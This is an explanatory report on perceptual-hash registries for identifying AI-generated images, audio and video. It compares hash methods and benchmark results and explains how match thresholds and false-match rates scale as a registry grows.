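# How well perceptual-hash registries of AI-generated media withstand evasion and deliberate collisions

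## What a perceptual-hash registry does

A perceptual-hash registry is a database that records images, sound clips or videos produced by one or more AI systems. For each item, it stores a record of where the item came from and a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone slightly changes the content. It need not store the media themselves. A person or platform that finds a suspicious picture can compute its hash, search the registry for a close match, and trace the picture to the system that made it, even if the file has lost its name and metadata.

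Mohit, Aggarwal and Gondhalekar (2026) argue in *Provenance Verification of AI-Generated Images via a Perceptual Hash Registry* that such tracing is needed most when images are uploaded to social media, where a synthetic image made for propaganda or fraud can reach millions of people. Anyone who acts on a search result has to know what a match, or the lack of one, shows. False matches and missed matches can happen by chance or be caused by people who stand to gain from them.

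### Codes that tolerate small changes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel changes the code completely, so the hash can show whether two files are identical but can't match an image to a copy that a messaging app has compressed. A perceptual hash depends on coarse features of the content, such as the broad layout of light and dark, so a compressed or brightened copy gets the same code or a similar one.

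Nearness here means Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two codes of equal length differ. Suppose a generated image has the eight-bit code 10110010, and a copy that someone has brightened and captioned has the code 10010011. The two codes differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. An unrelated photograph with the code 01100110 differs from the original in four positions, about what chance would give. An operator who treats any distance up to 2 as a match will link the copy, but not the photograph, to the original.

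Eight bits are far too few in practice. Of the 256 eight-bit codes, 37 lie within distance 2 of any given code, so if codes were spread evenly, about one in seven unrelated images would match by accident. Published designs use 64 or 96 bits.

A fingerprint is any identifier that software computes from content to match it. The term covers perceptual hashes as well as much longer descriptors. Some researchers also use it for the statistical traces that a model leaves in its outputs, which are a separate subject.

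### One image, from generation to lookup

When a commercial image generator delivers a picture to a user, the developer's software computes the picture's hash and writes it to the registry, along with the time, the platform's name and perhaps a signature. If the user posts the picture, other people may screenshot, crop, caption and repost it, and the first screenshot loses the original file's metadata.

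Some days later, one of these copies reaches a different platform. The platform computes the copy's hash with the same function the developer used and sends it to the registry, which finds the closest stored hash and measures the distance between the two. If that distance is within a threshold the operator set in advance, the registry reports a match and sends the platform the record of origin. The platform can then label the post, limit its spread or pass it to a human moderator.

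If no stored code is close enough, the platform still can't tell whether the upload is AI-generated. It may be an ordinary photograph, an image from a generator whose developer registers nothing, an image the registered generator made before registration began, or a registered image altered too heavily for its hash to match.

### Errors and attacks

Even when no one is trying to fool it, a registry makes two kinds of error. A missed copy is an altered version of a registered item whose hash differs from the registered hash by more than the threshold. A false match is an unrelated item whose hash happens to fall within the threshold. Loosening the threshold reduces missed copies but increases false matches.

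Researchers measure success by the detection rate, the share of altered copies that the search matches to the right entry, which is meaningful only alongside a stated false-match rate. The false-match rate can be given per pair, as the probability that two unrelated items match, or per query, as the probability that a search of the whole registry returns a false match. Because a search may involve millions of comparisons, the per-query rate can be much higher. False matches matter most to outsiders when they lead to false attribution, which means reporting authentic media as AI-generated or attributing media to the wrong system or user.

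Attackers can cause these errors on purpose. Evasion means altering a registered item so that it no longer matches its entry, which could let a fake circulate untraced. In a deliberate collision, the attacker alters an unrelated item until it matches an entry, which could make a genuine photograph look synthetic. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, call evasion "aversion" and describe the two attacks as the forced equivalents of a missed copy and a false match.

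Inversion is a privacy threat in which an attacker who obtains a stored fingerprint tries to reconstruct some of the original content. Singhi and colleagues warn that a leaked hash may let someone recover part of the prompt used to generate an image, and prompts can contain personal information.

How hard it is to evade the registry or create a deliberate collision depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the full hash function, while a black-box attacker does not and may only be able to submit items and observe the results.

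### What sets a registry apart from its neighbours

Watermarking is one of three other methods that address the same problem. The developer adds an imperceptible signal to the content before release, so a detector can look for it without a database of past outputs. This changes the content slightly, while a registry leaves it untouched. However, Singhi and colleagues point out that a registry needs more storage and is slower to search, because it holds one code per image while a watermark needs only one per creator.

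Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits that travels with the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls this record a manifest. A manifest can hold far more detail than a watermark, but file conversion, resizing or a screenshot can remove or break it, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A watermark or fingerprint can then act as a soft binding, a way to find the lost manifest.

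A classifier estimates from the media alone whether they are synthetic. It needs no cooperation from the generator's developer, so it can cover images that nobody registered. Unlike a classifier's estimate, a registry match points to a particular entry that someone can check.

### Two published designs

Singhi and colleagues designed a registry meant to keep its contents secret from everyone, including its operators. Their hash, DinoHash, is a 96-bit code derived from DINOv2, a neural network that extracts features from images. A group of parties, such as the company that owns the generator and a regulator, first creates a shared encryption key. The company hashes each image, encrypts the hash under that key, signs it and stores it. When a user submits an image for checking, the system encrypts its hash in the same way and computes the Hamming distances to the stored hashes without decrypting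 any of them. It does this with multi-party fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data and lets nobody read the result until enough of the parties cooperate. The user learns only whether the registry holds something close to the image.

The encrypted lookup protects against a leak and against a single operator who wants to browse. It doesn't stop anyone who has both the hash function and a copy of a registered image from computing that image's hash, and Singhi and colleagues allow for attackers with full access to the network. They therefore go too far in calling deliberate collisions impossible in their framework because an attacker never sees the stored hashes. Resistance to such collisions depends on DinoHash itself, which they trained against adversarial changes. They built the encrypted lookup only as a proof of concept, and they expect the extra computation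 to be a burden in real-time use.

When the lookup finds no match, the system passes the image to a classifier. The best version averaged 78 percent accuracy across four commercial generators, ranging from 98 percent on DALL-E 3 to 58 percent on DALL-E 2. Half the images in each test set were real, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. Answers from the registry and the classifier therefore deserve very different degrees of trust, and an interface that merged them into one verdict would keep users from knowing which they had received.

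Mohit and colleagues are more concerned about tampering than secrecy. They want a registry that several competing companies can write to but none can revise without detection. Each participating generator computes a 64-bit hash of each image with pHash, a standard function that summarises an image's coarse structure, and submits the hash when it creates the image. The full hashes stay in ordinary storage with their timestamps and platform names. Only short cryptographic commitments go onto a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can recompute a commitment to check whether the stored data still match it.

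To keep searches fast, the system sorts the hashes into 65,536 buckets according to sixteen of their 64 bits. It then searches the query's own bucket and the 136 others whose sixteen-bit labels differ from it by one or two bits. With a million registered images, the system compares the query with about 2,000 hashes instead of a million. If an alteration flips three or more of those sixteen bits, however, the search misses the original, even when the total distance is well within the threshold.

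To test accuracy, Mohit and colleagues registered 30,000 images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E. They queried the registry with the same images, 30,000 edited versions, and 30,000 real photographs and artworks. At a threshold of 6 bits, the search found 98.1 percent of the registered images and wrongly matched 0.15 percent of the real ones. Widening the search to buckets up to four bits away raised these figures to 99.0 and 0.19 percent.

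The 98.1 percent figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because half of the images it should have found were unaltered, and an unaltered image always produces exactly the hash on file. Among the edited images alone, the narrower search found about 96 percent. The edits named in the paper include blur, noise, colour changes and overlaid text, but not cropping, which is one of the most common edits. The 0.15 percent error rate amounts to 45 mistakes among 30,000 real images. The same rate would produce 1,500 mistakes among a million uploads of real images, and the registry tested was far smaller than a commercial generator would need.

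The blockchain does nothing about these errors. It can show that nobody has altered an entry since its registration, but not that the entry was honest or that the picture in question corresponds to it. Mohit and colleagues assume that participating companies register correctly, and warn that without rules on who may write to the ledger, malicious users could flood it with false entries. They also exclude from their protection an attacker who optimises new images to collide with registered hashes. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with their rule that a match at distance zero "conclusively" flags an image.

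The paper is also inconsistent about failed searches. The text states that the system cannot recognise images from generators outside the scheme, but the verification flowchart labels every upload beyond the threshold "Non-Match (Authentic)". A platform that followed the flowchart would label every synthetic image from those generators as authentic.

### Registries in commercial use

The clearest public example is in music. In April 2025 Udio, which makes song-generating software, announced a partnership with Audible Magic, which has supplied music recognition to online platforms for more than 25 years. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*, every Udio track would automatically enter Audible Magic's identification system as it was created, so that streaming services and distributors could recognise it and apply the appropriate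 licensing rules. Audible Magic (2025) stressed that the fingerprints come directly from the company that made the music. This makes the record more reliable, because nobody has to judge afterwards whether a song is synthetic.

The companies planned to introduce the system over the following months. In October 2025, however, Udio settled a copyright suit with Universal Music Group. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reports that the agreement keeps users' songs inside the Udio app, so they cannot go to streaming services. A registry for recognising Udio songs on those services is presumably less useful now.

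Suno, Udio's main competitor, had worked with Audible Magic since October 2024, but Audible Magic describes the arrangement as covering what users upload to Suno, not the songs Suno generates. According to Gizmodo's *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs*, Suno said in August 2026 that it would adopt watermarking and fingerprinting to help music platforms trace its songs. Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* described the details as vague.

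OpenAI has said several times that it can search its own past outputs. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) mentions an internal search tool that uses "technical attributes of generations" to help verify whether an image came from OpenAI's model. Six months later, OpenAI wrote in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that internal reverse-image and audio search tools could trace videos to Sora, its video generator, "with high accuracy". It repeated the claim in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), a month before it withdrew Sora. None of the three posts explains how the search represents an image or a sound, or gives an error rate. Outsiders could not measure the error rate either, because the tools were internal.

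More recent documents emphasize watermarks and signed metadata. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a watermark paired with unspecified "internal tooling". The provenance section of the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, covers only signed metadata and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. The public checking tool that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 looks for those same two signals, and the company's description of it doesn't mention searching past outputs.

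A registry's results should be interpreted as cautiously as OpenAI interprets those of its checker. OpenAI explains on its help page that a detected signal means one of its tools probably processed the file, but doesn't show who created the content or how much of it the model generated. For example, someone may have uploaded their own photograph for editing. If the checker finds nothing, OpenAI draws no definite conclusion, because the file could still have come from one of its products.

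## Choosing a hash function and checking what it survives

Mohit and colleagues built their registry on pHash, a hand-designed algorithm, while Singhi and colleagues built theirs on a neural network. The choice of hash function determines which altered copies a registry can still recognise. If cropping a picture changes its hash as much as replacing it with another picture would, no threshold can tell the cropped copy from an unrelated image.

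### How PDQ turns an image into 256 bits

*MONET* (2026) used pHash to remove duplicates from its image dataset. pHash shrinks a greyscale copy of the image to 32 by 32 pixels, measures its broadest patterns of light and dark, and keeps 64 of these measurements as one bit each. PDQ, which Meta (then Facebook) released in 2019, works in a similar way but in finer detail. Facebook acknowledged its debt to pHash in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), but said that it had built PDQ from the ground up.

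According to the documentation of a Go version on pkg.go.dev, the software first scales the image down to at most 512 by 512 pixels and keeps only its brightness. A smoothing filter then averages neighbouring pixels and reduces the image to 64 by 64 values. These steps remove most fine texture and compression noise.

Next, a discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the small picture as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern alternates between light and dark at its own horizontal and vertical rates, and a coefficient records how strongly it contributes. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 block of 256 coefficients for the patterns that alternate most slowly. It then writes 1 for each coefficient above the block's median and 0 for each of the others.

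The software also computes a quality score from how sharply brightness changes across the picture. A picture of a blank wall or a clear sky scores low, and an operator can decline to register such an image because its hash would contain little information about it.

Thresholding at the median normally gives every code 128 ones and 128 zeros. If two such codes both have ones in *k* positions, they differ in 2(128 − *k*) positions, so their distance is even. Codes of unrelated images should share about 64 ones and differ in about 128 bits.

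*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others. PDQ distances clustered tightly around half the bits. A wavelet-based hash from a popular software library did much worse, giving the same code to 5,527 photographs. At that rate, a large registry would return false matches even with a threshold of zero.

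### How a neural network turns an image into a vector

A learned descriptor is a vector of a few hundred numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Software usually compares two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are close to perpendicular. What each number measures depends on the examples and objectives used to train the network, and engineers do not specify it.

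Copy detectors are networks trained to recognise altered copies. SSCD's developers heavily altered each training picture in several ways, then trained the network to produce similar vectors for versions of the same picture and dissimilar vectors for different pictures. They also added an entropy regulariser to the training objective, which spreads the vectors out so that unrelated images do not cluster.

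The ISC21 winner is the network that came first in the descriptor track of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a contest in finding altered copies among a million images. Its developers trained it with a large memory bank, a store of earlier vectors that supplies more non-matching examples. They also corrected each finished vector by subtracting the vectors of similar-looking images known to be unrelated.

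DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network trained without labels to give similar vectors for a picture and its cropped, blurred or recoloured versions. Its vectors mostly describe what a picture shows, which helps it match copies that have changed shape but may also make it match two separate photographs of the same object.

DinoHash, by Singhi and colleagues, compresses such a vector into a 96-bit code. It reduces the 768 numbers from the mid-sized DINOv2 network to 96 by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It then rescales the 96 numbers so that, across the training images, they are uncorrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative. The sign of each number determines one bit. If the bits behaved like independent, fair coin tosses, two unrelated images would have the same code with probability 2⁻⁹⁶.

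Multiplying the vector by a matrix of random numbers and keeping only the signs also produces bits. The codes of two vectors separated by an angle θ then differ in each bit with probability θ/180°. At 18°, two 256-bit codes would differ in about 26 bits, while the codes of unrelated vectors at right angles would differ in about 128. If the operator keeps the matrix secret, the code is keyed and outsiders can't compute it.

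### The October 2026 benchmark

Developers tend to test their hash on their own images, against competing methods they chose. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 35 fingerprinting methods under one protocol, 21 for images, six for audio and eight for video. All three work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software, but they state that the company developed none of the methods and has no commercial ties to the people who did. They have published their scripts and the result of every query, so others can check the figures.

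For images, the researchers used product photographs from Amazon listings. They registered 5,000 and added 100,000 others as distractors, then removed 6,015 distractors that were near-copies of registered pictures, leaving 98,985 entries. To test detection, they queried the registry with 2,000 of the registered photographs, each unaltered and in 35 altered versions, for a total of 72,000 queries. The alterations included recompression, rotation and simulated screenshots. The study used 79 kinds of alteration across all three media.

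They put unregistered photographs through the same alterations, then used one group of them to choose each method's threshold and a second group to check it. The main limit was a per-pair false-match rate of one in ten million, which in a registry of this size would produce about one false match per hundred unregistered queries. The 27,684 queries in the first group required 2.74 billion comparisons, so the limit allowed about 274 false pairs, enough to measure the rate directly. A registered photograph counted as detected only if the right entry ranked first and passed the threshold.

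| Image method | Detected at the strict limit | Right entry came first | Stored size | Time per image | Licence for commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 75.5% | 91.9% | 1,024 bytes | 8.3 ms (GPU) | Doubtful |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 92.9% | 2,048 bytes | 2.7 ms (GPU) | Doubtful |
| DINOv2-B (mid-sized) | 65.0% | 87.2% | 3,072 bytes | 3.9 ms (GPU) | Yes |
| DINOv2-S (small), keyed code | 51.9% | 83.2% | 32 bytes | 1.7 ms (GPU) | Yes |
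| PDQ | 49.5% | 57.9% | 32 bytes | 31 ms (CPU) | Yes |
| ISCC Image-Code | 42.7% | 55.8% | 8 bytes | 11 ms (CPU) | Yes |
| pHash | 37.3% | 56.3% | 8 bytes | 5.2 ms (CPU) | Yes |
| DinoHash | 23.7% | 76.9% | 12 bytes | 3.6 ms (GPU) | None stated |

The ISCC Image-Code is the image part of the International Standard Content Code, an ISO standard and the only open fingerprint on C2PA's list of soft-binding methods. Like pHash, it is a 64-bit DCT hash, but its software trims plain borders before hashing.

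The percentages are averages over a fixed list of alterations, about half of which reframe the picture or cover part of it. A platform that mainly receives recompressed copies would detect a far larger share than the table suggests, and one that mainly receives screenshots would detect a far smaller share. The percentages also depend heavily on removing near-copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues left near-copies in and counted them as different products, no method they rechecked detected more than 24 percent.

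The copy detectors may lead partly because SSCD and the ISC21 winner were trained on DISC21, the dataset made for the 2021 challenge. On a sample from that dataset, the ISC21 winner scored 0.917 for average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well correct matches rank above wrong ones, while the small version of DINOv2 scored 0.444. On the product photographs, the scores were closer, at 0.815 and 0.703. None of the test images came from an AI generator, so the ranking could differ in a registry of synthetic pictures.

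### Compression, crops and screenshots

Almost every method found the right original after compression, resizing or a change of brightness or colour. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) had reported the same for 225,887 images from Australian police investigations into child exploitation. After each file was converted to a randomly chosen format, 99.96 percent of the images stayed within 30 bits of their original code, PDQ's recommended limit, and nearly 95 percent kept exactly the same code. Shrinking an image to 256 pixels on its longer side did little harm, but at 32 pixels the codes became unreliable.

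The two families respond differently to cropping. Each PDQ coefficient measures a wave positioned relative to the edges of the frame, so moving the edges changes nearly all the coefficients. Dalins and colleagues found that trimming less than 5 percent of an image pushed its hash past the 30-bit limit for a match, and that after trimming about 20 percent, the hash was almost as far from the original as an unrelated image's. In the benchmark, after a centred crop that kept 70 percent of each side, PDQ ranked the right entry first in none of the queries and the ISCC code did so in 12 percent, compared with 91 percent for the small DINOv2 network and 98 percent for SSCD.

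Rotation has a similar effect. Turning a picture by 15 degrees defeated PDQ completely. Quarter turns and mirror images are easier to handle because they only swap the wave patterns or reverse the signs of some coefficients, so software can derive the codes of all eight orientations from one transform. Searching with all eight raised PDQ's detection rate from 49.5 to 54.6 percent. Dalins and colleagues had been more sceptical of the extra codes because they tried them against crops and arbitrary rotations, where matching would have required a threshold near 60 bits, which would have produced many more false matches.

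The ISCC code was the only hand-designed hash to recognise every image that had gained a wide plain border, because it has a trimming step. But it ranked the right entry first for only 52 percent of copies with random noise, compared with 100 percent for PDQ.

Pictures were hardest to match when they had become part of a larger one. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this by pasting images at half size onto other photographs and, separately, by placing them inside a screenshot template. The ISC21 winner did best on the pasted images, ranking the right entry first for 58 percent of them. No method exceeded 18 percent on the screenshots. The best results among methods with permissive licences were 21 percent on the pasted images and 4 percent on the screenshots, and no hand-designed hash found any of the images in either test.

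All these methods summarise the whole frame in one code or vector, so the surrounding material counts as much as the picture. A platform could crop a screenshot down to the picture before hashing it, but the benchmark did not include that step.

Covering part of an image causes a milder version of the same problem. Dalins and colleagues placed an opaque logo in the corner of each image, sized to a quarter of the image's shorter side, and PDQ missed just over half of the copies. Small captions caused far fewer misses.

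Kazempourradi and colleagues also edited parts of 500 registered photographs, for example by replacing a patch with material from another picture or filling it in with software, to make 6,000 altered images. SSCD ranked the right original first for 97.9 percent of them, PDQ for 74.6 percent and the ISCC code for 50.2 percent. But the right original could rank first and still miss the threshold for a match. Even at a looser threshold that allowed a false match for one in a hundred unregistered queries, SSCD accepted 99 percent of images with 1 percent of their area changed but only 33 percent of those with a quarter changed. Because small edits usually pass, a match can't show that a picture is unaltered.

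### Why DinoHash fell behind

Singhi and colleagues designed DinoHash for AI-generated images, and their results look much better than its place in the table. They report that it improved average bit accuracy, the share of bits that stay the same after an image is altered, by 12 percent over the best existing methods. But Kazempourradi and colleagues measured a detection rate of 23.7 percent, less than half that of PDQ.

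The two findings are compatible because the tests compared DinoHash with entirely different methods. Singhi and colleagues compared it with two watermarks and with NeuralHash, Apple's learned hash for detecting child abuse images. The benchmark excluded NeuralHash because the only available copy of its weights came from a phone and has no licence. DinoHash could therefore outperform NeuralHash and still perform worse than PDQ.

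The false-match rates also mean different things. Singhi and colleagues tested DinoHash on a million images but considered its false-match rate too small to measure, so they calculated it with a formula that treats each of the 96 bits as a fair coin toss. On that assumption, a threshold of 22 bits would keep false matches below one in ten million pairs.

Real pictures share backgrounds, subjects and layouts, so some unrelated pairs agree on many more bits than random hashes would. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their threshold from observed false matches, a method that would give a stricter threshold wherever such pairs are common. DinoHash ranked the right original first in 76.9 percent of queries, so most of its missed matches occurred because the threshold rejected a correct candidate.

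Code length probably made this worse. The keyed code from the small DINOv2 network uses 256 bits and detected more than twice as many copies, although it starts from a weaker network than DinoHash. DinoHash has only 96 bits, so each one-bit change in its threshold is a large step. At the looser per-query limit, its threshold wrongly matched 0.2 percent of new unregistered queries when 1 percent was allowed, presumably because loosening it by one more bit would have exceeded the limit. The benchmark can't isolate the effect of length, since DinoHash also had extra training against attacks.

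The test images also differed. Singhi and colleagues drew theirs from DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated pictures that they had also used to fine-tune the hash. Product photographs on white backgrounds differ greatly from those pictures, and bits that are evenly balanced on one collection may be unbalanced on the other. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DinoHash also did poorly on the DISC21 sample, with an average precision of 0.212 against 0.460 for DINOv2-B.

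The alterations differed more than their names suggest. Singhi and colleagues simulated a screenshot by cropping a fifth from every side and compressing the result heavily. They then adjusted or blurred the image and, for the detection curves, also erased a square and added text. This test is demanding, but it doesn't include rotating the image or placing it inside another one.

Neither study measured false matches on a large set of synthetic images, so an operator who wants to use DinoHash for such images should do that.

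### Audio and video

For audio, Kazempourradi and colleagues searched 6,350 recordings of music and speech, 1,000 of them registered, using 20 alterations. They had too few unregistered recordings to test a false-match limit of one in ten million, so they allowed false matches for 1 percent of unregistered queries.

Chromaprint, an open-source system that stores a sequence of short codes and looks for the time offset at which two sequences line up, detected 70.4 percent of copies. The audfprint system, which records the positions of peaks in the sound spectrum, detected 66.0 percent. NMFP, a neural network for identifying music, led with 86.2 percent, but its developers had trained it on the collection that supplied the benchmark's music, which may explain part of its lead.

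Compression had little effect on any of the audio methods. Given a five-second excerpt from a 30-second track, Chromaprint and NMFP ranked the right recording first every time, but the 64-bit ISCC audio code, which condenses the whole file, did so for only 10 percent of excerpts. Nearly all the methods failed when the pitch was raised by two semitones. Chromaprint found 1 percent of those copies and NMFP 6 percent. CLAP, a network that describes what a recording sounds like, found 91 percent but did badly with background noise.

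The video test was much smaller, with 120 registered five-second clips, 323 distractors and 24 alterations. Only 20 unregistered clips were available for setting thresholds. Thresholds meant to falsely match 1 percent of unregistered queries falsely matched 3.2 to 6.8 percent, so the detection rates are only a rough guide.

The 256-bit ISCC video code detected 65.2 percent of copies, and Meta's TMK+PDQF detected 63.1 percent. TMK+PDQF combines unrounded PDQ values from many frames into a summary of the clip over time. Averaging SSCD or DINOv2 vectors over a clip ranked the right video first about 95 percent of the time and worked despite large crops and rotations. But these two methods detected only about 54 percent of copies at the threshold, because clips from the same film have similar averages. No method could reliably find a clip shown in a small window inside another video.

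Dalins and colleagues tested TMK+PDQF on 3,366 police videos and found that it handled changes of format, size and bitrate well. It was much less successful when a five-second title was added to the start of a video.

### Robustness, storage, speed and licence

The image methods differ little in computing cost. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that fingerprinting a million images costs $1.29 with PDQ, $0.66 with the small DINOv2 network and $2.81 with the ISC21 winner.

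Storage differs more, since a hundred million images would take 3.2 gigabytes as PDQ codes and about 307 gigabytes as DINOv2-B vectors. Even 307 gigabytes is modest for a company running an image generator, but the benchmark didn't time searches over that many images. Binary codes like PDQ's are also easier to exchange between organisations and to compare under encryption, as Singhi and colleagues do.

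Hashes must give the same result on every machine, because the generator and the platform that checks an upload may use different hardware. On 200 test images, PDQ, pHash and the ISCC code were identical on a server and a laptop. DINOv2 and the other learned vectors differed only by rounding. Marr–Hildreth, an edge-based hash, differed on 89 percent of the images, and for 23 of them the difference was large enough that the file no longer matched itself.

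Licences rule out more options than cost does. The code for SSCD and the ISC21 winner is free to use, but their developers trained both on DISC21, which is licensed only for non-commercial use. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise against using either in a commercial service. The workshop abstract *DINOHash* describes its hash as open source and available in several software formats, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found no licence file for the code or the weights.

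For a company that expects cropped and rotated copies, DINOv2 is the strongest method it is clearly allowed to use. PDQ suits a registry whose copies are mostly recompressed or resized, and it also withstood deliberate attacks somewhat better than the learned methods. The keyed DINOv2 code takes no more space than PDQ and handles crops well, though its detection rate is close to PDQ's. A non-commercial archive or research group could use one of the copy detectors.

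An operator can also combine methods. *MONET* used pHash first to remove obvious duplicates, then SSCD to catch flips, large crops and colour shifts that pHash had missed. A registry that accepts a match from either method would find more copies, but it would also have the false matches of both, so its operator would have to set the two thresholds together.

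## Setting the match threshold as the registry grows

Every new entry in a registry gives an unrelated upload one more chance to match by accident. If an operator keeps the threshold chosen for a small registry, false matches become more common as the registry grows, even though the hash itself has not changed. The operator therefore has to decide how many false matches per search the service can tolerate, then find a threshold that stays within that limit at the size the registry will reach.

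### From one comparison to a whole search

When someone searches a registry of *N* entries with a picture that isn't in it, each entry has a small probability of matching by mistake. The expected number of false matches is the sum of these probabilities, *Np*, where *p* is their average. This holds even if the comparisons are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

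The chance that a search returns at least one false match is at most min(1, *Np*), because the number of false matches averages *Np* per search and every search that returns any adds at least one to the count.

With ten million entries and a false-match probability of *p* = 10⁻⁷ per comparison, a search returns one false match on average. The upper bound on the probability of at least one false match is then 1, which is uninformative. If the comparisons were independent, about 63 percent of searches would return at least one false match. Lowering *p* to 10⁻⁹ reduces the average to 0.01, so at most one search in a hundred returns a false match.

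The share of searches that return a false match can be well below *Np* because false matches cluster. A photograph of a plain white mug might match a hundred registered mugs while 99 other searches match nothing. That averages one false match per search, but only one search in a hundred returned any. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the share was close to *Np*, which was about 0.0099 (0.99 percent) with 98,985 entries and a per-pair limit of 10⁻⁷. PDQ returned a false match for 267 of 26,820 queries with unregistered photographs (1.0 percent), and the small DINOv2 network did so for 180 (0.67 percent).

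By the same relation, a false-match rate measured on a small registry can understate the rate after the registry grows. Mohit and colleagues wrongly matched 45 of 30,000 real images to entries in a registry of 30,000. If each of those images matched a single entry, *p* was about 5 × 10⁻⁸. With the same threshold and the same kind of images, a registry of one million entries would produce 0.05 expected false matches per search, and one of ten million would produce 0.5.

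Tightening the threshold reduces detections. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered the per-pair false-match limit from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, SSCD's detection rate fell from 71.2 to 69.7 percent and that of the small DINOv2 network from 61.2 to 57.1 percent. At 10⁻⁸, two short codes, pHash and the 64-bit ISCC code, had no usable threshold because unrelated photographs shared exactly the same code more often than the limit allowed.

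### What an ideal 256-bit hash would do

In theory, a long hash should make false matches vanishingly rare. If every bit were an independent, fair coin toss, the number of bits in which two unrelated codes differ would follow a binomial distribution. At a threshold of 31 bits, the false-match rate would be

P(distance ≤ 31) = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸

Here C(256, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* bits differ. The sum in brackets is about 9.6 × 10³⁹, and 2²⁵⁶ is about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. PDQ distances are normally even, so a threshold of 31 accepts the same pairs as the recommended limit of 30.

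A platform that ran a hundred million searches a day against ten million entries would make 10¹⁵ comparisons daily. With an ideal hash, it would wait about 10²² days for its first false match.

### Why real images match more often

Real pictures match far more often than this. When McKeown and Buchanan compared 50 million pairs of Flickr photographs, the closest pair had PDQ codes only 10 bits apart. One such pair in 50 million is a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single pair, but it is more than 10²⁹ times the ideal rate.

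One cause is that the bits of a code are not independent. Across pairs of ideal *n*-bit codes, the share of differing bits would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*, or 0.051 for the 96-bit NeuralHash. McKeown and Buchanan measured 0.060, about what 69 independent bits would give. PDQ was much closer to the ideal, at 0.0321 against 0.0313. In typical pairs, its bits therefore behave almost as if they were independent, so correlated bits can't explain a pair only 10 bits apart.

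The more important cause is that some pictures really do look alike. McKeown and Buchanan removed only files that were identical byte for byte, so their closest pair could be one photograph saved twice or two shots taken a second apart. In either case, the hash would have worked as intended. But linking a picture to an entry it didn't come from is still an error for a registry.

Adding the same material to unrelated pictures can also make their hashes more alike. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every photograph, the average pHash distance between unrelated images fell from 49 to 43 percent of the bits. PDQ's fell only from 50 to 48 percent, and NeuralHash's hardly changed. After they stamped a small logo on each photograph, at least one unrelated pair had identical pHash codes. A generator that stamps its own logo on every picture could cause the same problem.

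The coin-toss formula is therefore a poor basis for choosing a threshold. The version that Singhi and colleagues used for DinoHash also has a small error. Their rule accepts pairs whose number of matching bits equals the threshold, but their formula counts only pairs above it. At a distance of 22 bits, this understates the false-match rate by a factor of about 3.5, even if the bits are perfectly random.

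### How many reported matches are correct

How far a platform can trust a reported match depends on both the per-query rate and how many of its uploads are registered. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real platform.

Suppose people upload 100 million pictures a day and 1 percent of them are copies of registered outputs. If the registry detects 60 percent of these copies, it reports 600,000 correct matches. The other 99 million uploads produce false matches at the per-query rate the threshold allows.

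| False-match rate per query | Correct matches a day | False matches a day | Share of reported matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | 990,000 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 600,000 | 99,000 | 86% |
| 0.01% | 600,000 | 9,900 | 98% |

At a false-match rate of 1 percent, most reported matches are wrong, and each wrong match could label a genuine photograph as synthetic. The share of wrong matches rises as registered outputs become rarer among uploads. If only 0.1 percent of uploads were registered, one in seven reported matches would be wrong even at a false-match rate of 0.01 percent.

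The table keeps detection at 60 percent throughout, but a stricter threshold would lower it. If detection fell to 40 percent at the strictest setting, almost 98 percent of reported matches would still be correct, though the platform would miss another 200,000 copies a day. An operator who mainly wants reported matches to be correct should therefore accept lower detection to reduce false matches.

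Under the *Np* relation, a registry of ten million entries can guarantee a per-query rate of 0.01 percent if *p* is at most 10⁻¹¹, a thousandth of the lowest per-pair rate the benchmark could measure.

### Near-copies in the registry

The benchmark's product catalogue contained many near-identical pictures, such as one artwork on phone cases for different models, or one ring with different stones. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed these near-copies for their main tests. They then repeated the evaluation with a looser filter, which removed a picture only if two of three similarity measures agreed that it was a near-copy, and again with no filter.

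The table shows detection rates when the threshold allows a false match for 1 percent of unregistered queries.

| Method | Full clean-up | Looser clean-up | No clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 76.2% | 70.4% | 21.3% |
| SSCD | 72.5% | 60.1% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B | 65.3% | 54.2% | 20.1% |
| DINOv2-S, keyed code | 53.8% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
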